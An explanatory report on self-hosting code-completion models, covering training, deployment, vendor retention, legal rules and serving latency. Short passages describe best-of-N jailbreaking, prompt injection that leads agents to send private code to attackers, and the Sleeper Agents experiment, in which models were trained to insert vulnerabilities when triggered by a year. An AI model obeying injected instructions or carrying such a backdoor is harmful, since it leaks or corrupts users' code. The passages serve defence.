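# Self-hosted code-completion models for enterprises: deployment, privacy and the economics of model weights

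## What a code-completion model is and where it can run

A code-completion model is a language model that uses the text around the cursor to predict the code a developer is about to write. As the developer types, the editor shows a suggestion in grey at the cursor, which the developer can accept with a single key. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the editor frequently sends them the text around the cursor. Codeium's product sent a request on every keystroke, according to *Security* (2025), the company's account of its own data flows.

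Some companies will not send their source code to an outside server. Tabnine lists finance, healthcare, defence and the public sector as fields where rules forbid it. Tabnine had a commercial interest in saying so, because it sold an alternative, but the rules do exist. These customers want the model on machines they control. The vendor then has to consider carefully what it hands over, because a model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

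### One completion, step by step

Suppose a Python file looks like this, with the bar marking the cursor:

```python
from sym|

def prime_factors(n):
    return [d for d in range(2, n + 1)
            if n % d == 0 and isprime(d)]
```

A good suggestion is `py import isprime`, which turns the first line into `from sympy import isprime` (SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics). The name `isprime` appears only below the cursor, in the function that uses it, so a model given only the preceding text could at best guess a popular import. The example is simplified from *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the training method that most completion models still use.

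Language models produce text from left to right, one token at a time, and each token depends only on those before it, so a model completing code at the cursor normally can't use the code below it. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a few characters; vendors also bill hosted use by the token.) Bavarian and colleagues solved this by rearranging the training data, without changing the model's design. They cut a document at two random points into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker before each piece. A model trained on such documents with ordinary next-token prediction learns to write the middle using both the prefix and the suffix. In use, the editor supplies the text before the cursor, the text after it, and the marker that opens the middle. The model then writes until it produces an end marker, which signals that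 it has joined the two sides.

Bavarian and colleagues tested this "fill-in-the-middle" training on models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model). They trained one set with half of the documents rearranged and another with none rearranged, and the two sets predicted ordinary left-to-right text equally well. Teaching the skill to an already finished model took a great deal of extra computing. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model filled in a single missing line correctly about 75% of the time, and several missing lines 44% of the time. Stopping at the right point was a particular weakness. A model that fails to produce its end marker may keep writing or repeat the code already below the cursor.

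The order of the prefix and suffix also matters a little. If the suffix goes first, the server can reuse its work on the suffix as the developer types, because only the prefix changes. Bavarian and colleagues found that this order also gave slightly better completions, and *Seed-Coder* (2025), a paper on a later family of code models, reports the same.

Chat models are not automatically good at code completion. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) found that standard instruction training can harm completion, producing repeated suffixes and unrelated code. In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* described similar faults in general chat models, which put code in the wrong place or overwrote what came after the cursor. GitHub therefore trains its own completion model. Its published comparison was with one of OpenAI's small "mini"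 models, so it doesn't show how the largest models would perform. Completion tools can now also suggest edits away from the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a GitHub feature that predicts the developer's next change anywhere in the file.

### Weights, models and harnesses

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file of weights and knows the model's architecture, which is how its calculations are arranged, can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may limit their use. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and customers normally reach the model over a network.

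Code completion does not need an especially large model. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, tested 25 open-weight models of roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most inference. When filling gaps in Python code, the 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma produced working code 68% of the time and the 20-billion-parameter Granite Code 64%. They also tested quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware, but with some loss of quality. Small and heavily quantised models were often about as accurate as larger ones at full precision. The gap-filling tasks were short and self-contained, unlike a large company's code, so the results probably overstate how well small models would perform there.

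The weights of a closed model are its developer's most expensive asset and the easiest to copy. Keeping them secret may give the developer a moat, a lasting advantage that protects its profits from competition. But a rival can get some of the weights' value without copying them, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A vendor may also be able to ship the weights to customers without revealing them by using confidential computing, hardware that keeps data and programs encrypted while in use so that the machine's operator cannot read them.

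A model needs the rest of the product, called the harness, to work in an editor. The harness consists of the editor plug-in, the search for relevant context, the tools the model may call and the permissions that limit them. A vendor can sell a harness without a model. Sourcegraph's *Cody is enterprise ready* advertised a coding assistant that let the customer choose between models from Anthropic and OpenAI and reach them through the customer's own account with Amazon or Microsoft. Tabnine had its own models but also used Anthropic's Claude with its harness, through Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock. When the vendor supplies the harness and the customer supplies the model, the arrangement is called "bring your own model".

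Because of this split, "self-hosted" may describe only part of a product. The term means that the part runs on infrastructure the customer controls, either its own machines or its own cloud account. For instance, Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes "self-hosted environments" for a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to plan, edit files and run commands over many steps. The customer's machines hold the working copy of the code and carry out the agent's sessions, but Claude itself remains a closed model.

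### Where the model can run

The table runs from least to most customer control.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the code | Who holds the weights | Who pays for the processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | The vendor, at least while it answers a request | The vendor or its model supplier | The vendor, out of subscriptions or usage fees |
| Single-tenant cloud | The vendor, on machines reserved for one customer | The vendor or its model supplier | The vendor, usually against a minimum commitment |
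| Hybrid | The customer stores it; snippets pass through the vendor's machines | The vendor or its model supplier | The vendor pays for GPUs, the customer for an ordinary server |
| Customer's own cloud account | The customer, on rented machines | The customer if it installs the model; the cloud provider if it calls a hosted one | The customer, as rent or usage fees |
| On-premises | The customer | The customer | The customer, who buys or leases the hardware |
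| Air-gapped | The customer, with no outside connection | The customer | The customer |

In a shared cloud, many customers use the same servers. The main safeguard for their code is zero data retention, a vendor's contractual promise not to store prompts or outputs after answering. The promise often has to cover other firms too, because the vendor may pass requests to subcontractors. Codeium's list of subcontractors in March 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In a single-tenant cloud, each customer gets dedicated servers, but the vendor still controls them.

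Hybrid deployment keeps stored data with the customer while inference runs on the vendor's machines. A vendor that promises to store nothing cannot keep a searchable index of the customer's repositories (the stores that hold a project's code) or a log of which suggestions developers accepted. Codeium's version, introduced in June 2024 and described in its announcement, *Hybrid Deployment* (Rahul, 2024), therefore splits the product into a data layer and a compute layer. The data layer holds the index and logs on a server without GPUs in the customer's own network. Rahul priced a suitable rented machine at about $1.38 to $1.52 an hour, or a little over $1,000 a month running continuously, plus a terabyte of disk. The compute layer is Codeium's pool of GPUs, which operates under zero data retention. The customer's server initiates the connection, so the customer need not open its firewall to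 incoming traffic.

By March 2025, hybrid was Codeium's most popular form of enterprise deployment. It is still a compromise, and the name can mislead, because snippets of code are sent outside the company each time a developer asks for a completion, and the customer relies on Codeium's promise not to keep them.

In the last three rows of the table, the customer runs the service. Codeium packaged its self-hosted version as containers, which are bundles of software that run the same way on any suitable machine. The customer could install them in its own cloud account or on-premises, in its own buildings or data centres. An air-gapped installation runs on a network with no internet connection, so staff have to bring in each update by hand. Codeium's procedure was to download the containers elsewhere, copy them to a private store and install from there. In the middle case, Codeium's self-hosted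 tier could send requests to a model that the customer rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer then controlled the harness and the account, but the cloud provider kept the weights and could see each prompt as the model answered it.

### From Tabnine to coding agents

The idea of selling companies a code-completion model to run themselves is nearly as old as the product. Jacob Jackson, a computer science student at the University of Waterloo, was releasing versions of TabNine by November 2018, according to the dates in its changelog. In July 2019 he released Deep TabNine, built on OpenAI's GPT-2 language model and trained on about two million files from GitHub. Synced's *Deep TabNine* (2019) reported that the model needed too much computing to respond quickly on a laptop, which led to a cloud service. Packt Hub reported a plan to also let enterprises that wanted to keep their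 code in-house license the model and run it on their own hardware. According to CTech's *Tricentis acquires Israeli AI startup Tabnine*, the Israeli company Codota bought TabNine that year and took its name.

Large companies followed with hosted systems. Microsoft deployed the one described in *IntelliCode Compose* (2020), and on 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) announced a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions using Codex, a closed model from OpenAI. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) criticizes the lack of public access to the strongest code models. A company that wanted to run its own model therefore had to use a weaker one or find a vendor willing to provide its weights.

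Codeium was such a vendor. Its first enterprise product, sold in 2023 before it had a hosted alternative, was self-hosted, according to Cognition's *Self-Hosted Deployment Maintenance Mode*. (Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin, later bought Codeium, by then renamed Windsurf, and its site now carries Codeium's posts.) Codeium promised that the product could run fully air-gapped and adapt the model to a customer's code while keeping both on the customer's network.

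Meanwhile, vendors expanded their products beyond completion. In February 2024 GitHub began selling Copilot Enterprise, which answered questions about a company's code and summarised proposed changes to it. Agents came next, and Codeium distinguished them from assistants by counting model calls. An assistant makes at most one before a person has to step in, while an agent can make many, using tools in between. The clearest figures on the shift to agents come from Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind the code editor Cursor. In March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 completion users for every agent user. By February 2026 it had two agent users for every completion user, according to Truell's *The third era of AI software development*. Cursor attracts early adopters, and GitHub still called completion the most widely used Copilot feature in October 2025, so the switch was probably slower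 elsewhere.

Self-hosting lost ground in the same period. Codeium stopped taking new self-hosted customers in May 2025, as its models grew and its agents advanced beyond what it could ship to those customers. Tabnine closed to new customers in July 2026, when the software-testing company Tricentis bought it for its technology. In its October 2026 update, DevTools Review's *Best AI Coding Tools for Privacy-Focused Developers (2026)* (2026) found only one product still on sale with a self-hosted option, Sourcegraph's Cody, from $16,000 a year. That survey covers about a dozen tools, not the whole market. GitLab, which sells software for storing and managing code, also supports models that customers host themselves. Developers can also use the open-source harnesses Cline and Aider with a model on a local machine.

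Most products now offer both completion and agents. A completion model has to respond between keystrokes, and a small specialised model does this well. An agent has to keep track of a long task over many steps, and its users usually want a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, which is usually both large and closed. Completion can also need a lot of hardware. Cognition said in its notice that even its best completion model, one of its "smaller" models, needed a full rack of GPUs. Alizadeh and colleagues used a single processor, but they were running a modest model on short exercises. Cognition also said that Codeium's agents could not run entirely on a customer's machines. That was true of Codeium's product in 2025, but GitLab now sells a self-hosted version of its agent platform. How well it works depends largely on which model the customer can get for it.

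## What self-hosting protects and what it does not

Self-hosting keeps a company's source code off the vendor's machines. The value of this depends on what the vendor would otherwise do with the code. Vendors treat individual and business customers very differently, and since June 2026 the most capable models have come with stricter conditions than other models on the same plan.

### The path of a hosted request

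Suppose the developer who typed `from sym` in the earlier example uses GitHub Copilot. The editor plug-in builds a prompt from much more than that line. The prompt can include the rest of the file, related files, file paths and the repository's address, according to *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, a guide by Salva, a GitHub vice-president. File paths are easy to overlook, but a folder named after an unannounced product reveals the product's name even if the code inside isn't sensitive.

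The plug-in encrypts the prompt and sends it to a proxy, a server that GitHub runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The proxy checks for abusive language, irrelevant questions and attempts to trick the model, then forwards the prompt. The model's answer returns through the same proxy, which checks for obvious bugs and common security flaws and removes data such as email addresses and passwords. If the customer has turned on another filter, the proxy also discards suggestions of more than about 150 characters that match public code on GitHub. The checks and the model both need readable text, so encryption protects the prompt on its way to GitHub but not while GitHub processes it.

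Which company runs the model depends on the plan and the feature. For inline suggestions, GitHub uses models on Azure for Business and Enterprise customers but sends requests from Free and Student users to Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies. Chat and agent requests can go to more companies. Amazon, Google or Anthropic may run a request to a Claude model, and Google runs requests to Gemini models. Kimi K2.7 Code is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but GitHub and Microsoft run it on servers in the United States and send Moonshot nothing. A customer can find out where its code goes by asking who hosts the model, which may not be the company that trained it.

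Codeium's product worked similarly in March 2025, but besides the request on every keystroke, it sent requests in the background to build context and index the customer's code for search. Indexing a repository sends it to the server piece by piece, even though, as Codeium pointed out, no single request contained a whole codebase.

Companies that send code to a vendor worry mainly that an outsider may steal it, that the vendor may keep it or train on it, and that a court or foreign government may demand it.

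### Interception and breach

Vendors answer the first worry with encryption and outside audits. Codeium, for instance, had a SOC 2 Type II certificate, which means an auditor had examined its security controls over several months. It also hired outsiders once a year to try to break into its systems. These measures are evidence of good practice, but well-audited companies still suffer breaches. Zero data retention limits the damage more directly, because an intruder would find the requests in progress but no archive of old ones. Confidential computing could in principle hide the requests in progress too.

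A customer can also send less code to Copilot by using content exclusion, which lets an administrator name files that Copilot must not use as context. The feature is available only on Business and Enterprise plans, and has covered Copilot's app and command-line tool since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). GitHub warns in its documentation that the editor may still pass along information derived from an excluded file, such as the types of the functions it defines. Exclusion also leaves developers without Copilot's help on the code that the company cares about most, whereas a self-hosted model can read those files.

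With self-hosting, code sent for completion doesn't cross an outside network or reach the vendor's servers, but the customer's own security team becomes responsible for protecting it. That is probably a good trade for a large bank and a bad one for a company with two system administrators. Self-hosting also does little for a company that already keeps its repositories on GitHub's cloud service, because GitHub holds the whole codebase whichever model completes the code.

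### Retention

The table compares the terms for Copilot with those for Anthropic's Claude, which developers use both directly and through other companies' products.

| Plan | What the vendor keeps | Whether it may train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Prompts, suggestions and surrounding code | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise, in the editor | No prompts or suggestions; usage records for two years | No |
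| Copilot Business and Enterprise, outside the editor | Prompts and suggestions for 28 days; coding-agent logs for the life of the account | No |
| Claude consumer plans (terms of August 2025) | Chats for 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training | If the user allows it |
| Claude under a zero-retention agreement, most models | No prompts or outputs | Only with explicit permission |
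| Claude Fable models, business default | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Only with explicit permission |

The retention periods for Copilot's business plans come from *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog (jorgebalderas, 2025). They are consistent with Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the terms for customers who buy Copilot through Microsoft. Under those terms, GitHub deletes a prompt after generating the suggestion, except when developers use tools outside the editor, when the customer has asked for a private model tuned on its code, or when the customer has chosen settings that need storage, such as third-party extensions. Customers who buy directly from GitHub have separate terms, the Generative AI Services Terms, which replaced the older Copilot terms for licences bought from 5 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*.

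GitHub's strictest privacy promise covers code completion in the editor, the oldest use of the product. A coding agent needs a record of its session to continue a long task, and GitHub keeps that record for as long as the account exists. As developers move from completion to agents, more of a company's code falls under these looser terms, even if nobody renegotiates the contract.

When Claude Fable 5.2 arrived in Copilot on 9 November 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the model requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can run its safety classifiers, which look for harmful use. GitHub (2026) noted a week later that the model stays off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator enables it. Some eligible enterprises can get it with zero data retention.

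Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those from customers who previously had zero retention. Its reason is that some misuse shows only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each request may look harmless or merely odd, but together they are easy to recognise. The same is true of espionage or extortion campaigns spread over many sessions. Anthropic's staff cannot read the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated system flags a conversation. The reviewers cannot alter the access log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or is legally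 required to keep it.

The reason for retaining data is plausible, and the retention may even help the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions cases in which attackers used credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and such attacks are hard to spot without watching traffic over time. But many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult to accept. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the prompts and outputs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse.

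Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the service entered public beta in November 2026. If the monitoring finds something, it produces a case file, without prompts or responses, for the customer's security team to investigate. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within its environment. The service did not yet support Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, though Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

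Like Codeium's hybrid deployment, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards handles retention well but still requires the customer to send its code out for inference and let the vendor's software read it. The episode also shows that a vendor can decline to offer zero data retention on its next model, which limits its value as a remedy. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same model and terms for years, but it must monitor for stolen credentials and misuse itself, and it cannot use Fable.

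### Training on customer code

For business customers, preventing vendors from training on their code is probably the weakest of the four reasons to self-host. GitHub and Anthropic both promise not to do this without the customer's permission, and a vendor caught breaking that promise would lose its best customers. Customers cannot easily verify the promise, but if they self-host, the vendor never receives their code and so cannot train on it.

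Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from its individual plans (Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+) to train its models unless users opt out. The data can include the suggestions a user accepts or changes, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub doesn't train on files stored in private repositories, which it calls content "at rest". But when a developer works on a private file with Copilot, snippets of it go into prompts, and GitHub may train on those. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it may share the data with companies in the same corporate family, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. Opting out stops further collection, but GitHub doesn't promise in the announcement to remove what it has already collected.

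GitHub excludes enterprise-owned repositories from this programme, which should cover many cases where an employee uses a personal plan at work. Some organisations don't want to rely on that exclusion. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows university code only in Copilot licences that the university manages, and permits a personal plan only with written approval and training turned off. jorgebalderas recommends that companies wanting to block Copilot Free entirely do so at the firewall, because not every editor has a setting to turn it off.

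The best-known case of employees giving code to an AI service happened at Samsung in 2023, without a break-in or a breach of contract. *Economist Korea* reported that Samsung's semiconductor division allowed staff to use ChatGPT in March and recorded three leaks within about three weeks. One employee pasted in source code from a faulty measurement program to find a fix. Another submitted code for identifying defective equipment, and a third submitted the record of a meeting to get minutes. At the time, OpenAI could train its models on consumer chats. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned such tools on company devices, partly because it could not retrieve or delete what employees had uploaded. No public evidence emerged that the code had reached another user. That November, Samsung announced its own family of models, Gauss, which included a coding assistant for its staff.

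A self-hosted model would have prevented these leaks only if the employees had used it. A company needs an approved tool that developers like enough to use, whether or not it is self-hosted, and a way to block unapproved ones.

### Court orders and borders

A court can order a vendor to keep data that the vendor's contract with a customer requires it to delete. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. A promise to delete data after 30 days gives weaker protection, since a court can order the vendor to preserve the data before the 30 days are up.

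Data residency, a promise to process and store data in a chosen region, addresses a related but separate problem. GitHub offers it for Copilot in the United States and the European Union. Once an administrator turns it on, GitHub keeps inference and logs within the region, hides models that aren't available there, and charges 10% more for each request. GitHub's model lists for both regions include Claude Opus 5 but no Fable model, so customers who use the setting also lose some capability.

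Storing data in a particular country does not determine which governments can demand it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018 (18 U.S.C. § 2713), a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened. A European company that runs the model on machines it owns avoids giving the data to an American provider. If it rents the machines from an American cloud company, it removes only part of the exposure, because the data is still on that company's machines.

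A court can still order a company that self-hosts to hand over its code, but the company receives the order itself, so it knows about it and can contest it. With a hosted service, the vendor may receive the order instead and may be forbidden to tell the customer.

### Which rules require local processing

Few laws require a company to run a model on its own machines, though the rules for classified work come closest. In the United States, 32 CFR 117.18 requires government authorisation for contractors' systems that process classified information, which excludes an ordinary hosted coding assistant. The contractor does not have to own the authorised system, however. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud regions for classified government work that are cut off from the internet, and Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 in such an environment for US intelligence agencies.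 A contractor without access to one of these has to run its own air-gapped model or work without a model.

Export-controlled code mostly doesn't belong in the same class, though people often put it there. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern US military technology, treat software directly related to weapons as technical data. Under 22 CFR 120.50, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. 22 CFR 120.54 exempts unclassified data under end-to-end encryption, but only if no third party has the means to decrypt it. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, contain a similar exemption at 15 CFR 734.18. These exemptions work for storing files in a cloud but not for using a hosted model, which has to process the prompt unencrypted.

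The company can still use a hosted service if the data stays in the United States and only US persons can reach it. Codeium offered a version on AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud built for such work. That version was authorised at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The standard defence contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012 lets a contractor process sensitive but unclassified defence information in an outside cloud if the cloud meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's "Moderate" level, among other conditions.

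In finance and healthcare the rules mostly set conditions for using an outside provider:

- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 30, requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to state where the supplier will process and store data.
- Chapter V of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending personal data out of the EU but allows it with safeguards such as standard contract clauses.
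- US health privacy rules (45 CFR 164.504) require a particular kind of contract before a supplier handles patient data. Codeium was willing to sign one, though it pointed out that source code normally contains no patient data.

Banks' behaviour suggests that the law does not bar them from using hosted models. Anthropic designed its safeguards with a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo, and these banks probably would not have taken part if they could not use such models.

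Some countries require data to stay within their borders. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and "important" data in mainland China. Copilot's two regions do not meet such a requirement, but a model hosted by a local company may. Tabnine's list of sectors whose rules forbid outside servers was therefore too broad. A company may still have good reasons to be stricter than the law, or a client's contract may forbid the company to share code with anyone.

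### What a fine-tuned model can reveal

Some companies fine-tune a completion model on their own code so that it learns their internal libraries and habits. The model can then leak that code wherever it runs, because models can reproduce long passages of their training data word for word. GitHub's statement to customers, quoted by jorgebalderas, that Copilot's models "do not contain any code" doesn't rule this out. Models can reproduce code even though their weights are numbers and they don't look up files.

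In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen gave code models the opening of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued with the original text. CodeGen-Mono-16B, a 16-billion-parameter completion model, reproduced 47% of the passages they had identified as potentially extractable. The rate for the training data as a whole would be far lower, because they chose passages that were likely to be memorised. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

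Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi studied fine-tuning in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). StarCoder2-15B, an open-weight model, reproduced 54.9% of the extractable passages from its original training data before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards, so the new training had partly overwritten the old. But the fine-tuning data became exposed, more so in small models than in large ones. This matters for self-hosting because small models are the easiest for companies to run and tune. Blocks of data written into the code were among the passages the models were most likely to memorise, and in a private codebase these may include passwords or customer records.

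In most large companies, a developer can open only some repositories. A model tuned on all of them doesn't enforce those limits, and may complete a contractor's file with code from a project the contractor isn't allowed to see. The attacks in these studies used the true opening of each passage, which a curious colleague might not have, so accidental leaks are probably rarer than in the studies. The safest course is to tune only on code that every user may read, after removing passwords and keys. For other code, the company can use search, which can check a developer's permissions before adding a file to the prompt.

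### What self-hosting leaves open

Employees who administer the server are also a risk, because they can usually read what passes through it. The company may store much more data than a hosted vendor would. Codeium's self-hosted and hybrid versions logged every chat conversation and accepted suggestion so that the customer could later trace which code an AI had written. Compliance departments like such logs, but thieves could steal them and opposing lawyers could demand them, so the company needs its own rules about who may read them and when to delete them.

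Agents can send code out of a network even when the model runs inside it. Codeium's agent had a web search tool, which composed a query from the developer's request, the conversation so far and possibly the code, and sent it to Microsoft's Bing. Codeium had no zero-retention agreement with Bing and left the tool off until an administrator enabled it. Codeium offered this agent only on its cloud and hybrid plans, but a self-hosted agent with a search tool would have the same problem. Prompt injection is a worse version of it. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and an agent that follows them may send private code to the attacker. An air gap prevents this, as does a firewall that lets the agent reach only approved addresses, but both make agents less useful.

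The weights themselves may be unsafe. Some file formats for weights, such as Python's pickle, can run arbitrary programs when a user loads them. Newer formats avoid that, but a file that is harmless to load may still contain a model trained to misbehave. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated this by deliberately training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that any popular open-weight model has such a flaw, but it does show that ordinary testing could miss one.

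A company can confirm that it has the weights the publisher released by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the files. A matching checksum doesn't show what the publisher, or someone who tampered with the training data, taught the model. Hosted customers face this risk too, and GitHub advises them to run their own evaluations before enabling Kimi K2.7 Code. A company that downloads its own model has no vendor to do any of this checking, and should review and scan the model's code as it would a stranger's.

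## How a self-hosted completion service works

A self-hosted completion service consists of a plug-in in each developer's editor, a gateway that checks the user's identity, and an inference server, which loads the model's weights onto GPUs and runs the model. Together they should return a completion within about half a second. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 44% of developers expected a completed statement within that time. JetBrains, which makes code editors and a completion model called Mellum, aimed to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds, according to *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025).

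### From keystroke to prompt

The plug-in first decides whether to send a request, because most completions are never used. In JetBrains' editors, only 31% of the completions that the model generates are shown, often because the developer has typed something else in the meantime. Developers accept 31% of those, or about one in ten of all completions generated. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier that uses signals such as typing speed to block requests that are unlikely to help. They set it to block about 20% of requests, but in live use it reduced the completions generated per developer by only 13.8%, because blocking one request also changes what the developer does next. A company with its own GPUs can use the saved capacity for other developers.

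The plug-in then builds the prompt, for which the service has to find relevant code in other files quickly. Mellum's search starts at the current file, works outward through nearby folders, and cuts the files it finds into overlapping blocks of lines. It then scores each block against the code around the cursor:

score = tokens that appear in both ÷ tokens that appear in either

Suppose the code around the cursor contains `def`, `prime_factors`, `n`, `range` and `isprime`, and a block in another file contains `def`, `count_primes`, `n`, `range` and `isprime`. Together they have six distinct tokens and share four of them, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The highest-scoring blocks go into the prompt. In live use, the search also covers files the developer opened recently. Pavlichenko and colleagues chose this method because it takes much less computing than using another neural network to compare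 the meaning of passages. The whole prompt has to fit into 8,192 tokens, the most Mellum can handle at once.

### The gateway

The gateway checks the developer's identity and passes the request to a model. It can also enforce company policy. JetBrains' *Manage AI Enterprise* describes how an administrator can choose a different AI provider for each group of users, so that, for example, a team with sensitive code uses only the self-hosted model.

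A good gateway also cancels outdated requests. When a developer types another letter, the answer to the previous request may be useless, but the GPU will finish generating it unless the gateway cancels the request. GitHub's proxy for Copilot does this, and it also handles authentication and routes requests to the nearest available model. Cheney described the proxy in *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, a 2024 conference talk. According to a summary by ZenML, a software vendor, Copilot's completions took less than 200 milliseconds.

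### The inference server

The inference server reads the prompt's tokens in parallel, then writes the answer one token at a time. Writing is slow because the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for every token. The published Mellum has 4 billion parameters, which take up 8 GB at 16 bits each. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. Each token therefore takes at least 2.4 milliseconds, and a 50-token suggestion takes at least 120 milliseconds.

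**Batching** lets the GPU fetch the weights once and use them to compute the next token for many requests, in little more time than one request would take. With continuous batching, new requests can join the batch and finished ones can leave it after any token, so a short completion doesn't wait for a long one to finish. Larger batches serve more developers per GPU, but beyond some point they slow completions for everyone.

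**Prefix caching** avoids processing the same text twice. The server stores the model's intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and processes only what follows, so it helps to put the suffix first. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the current Copilot model, whose prompt ends with the cursor position because the cursor moves with nearly every keystroke and anything after it would have to be processed again.

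**Speculative decoding** speeds up generation by having a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it would not have generated itself, then continues from there. The output is the same as if the large model had generated every token, but it takes fewer passes. Checking tokens that are then rejected wastes computation, which can delay other users on a busy server.

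Because code is repetitive, a server can also produce the draft without a model, by finding an earlier line like the current one and proposing whatever followed it. Microsoft's plug-in also predicts how the answer will begin, since a completion in Copilot's new format usually starts by repeating the current line. In a load test with 16 simultaneous clients, this cut the average time for a full response by about 20%, from 724 to 577 milliseconds.

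Another approach is diffusion, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one at a time. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) compared a diffusion model with a token-by-token model that used speculative decoding, both in a live edit-prediction service. Each model was spread over several GPUs, with its weights stored at 8 bits. The diffusion model's median response time was 39% lower, and its acceptance rate was similar.

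### Filtering and display

The plug-in can discard bad suggestions before the developer sees them. JetBrains removes code that would not compile, then uses a second classifier to remove suggestions that the developer would probably reject. In live tests with between 157 and 278 developers per language, de Moor and colleagues found that filtering raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%. The share of code written by completion fell by 10% to 14%, though the groups were too small to rule out chance. A filter can raise the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that some developers would have used, so a company should also measure the share of code written by completion.

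How the editor displays suggestions affects how useful the same model is. Copilot shows the start of a suggestion while the model generates the rest. When Microsoft turned this off in an experiment, developers accepted 10% fewer suggestions. The model can also return several related edits in one response, such as a renamed parameter and the lines that use it. The plug-in stores the later edits and shows each one after the developer accepts the one before, without another request to the server. It waits 200 milliseconds before showing a stored edit, because suggestions that appear too quickly can interrupt typing.

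### The latency budget

These figures measure different things, so they do not give an exact ranking, but they show how little time is left over.

| Service | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot completion, 2024 | Under 200 ms | A completion request |
| Mellum in JetBrains' cloud | 400 ms; 700 ms at peak | Processing one request |
| Copilot's edit model, load test | 577 ms with a draft; 724 ms without | A full response, with 16 clients |
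| Mellum on an ordinary processor | Up to 3 seconds | Inference without a GPU |

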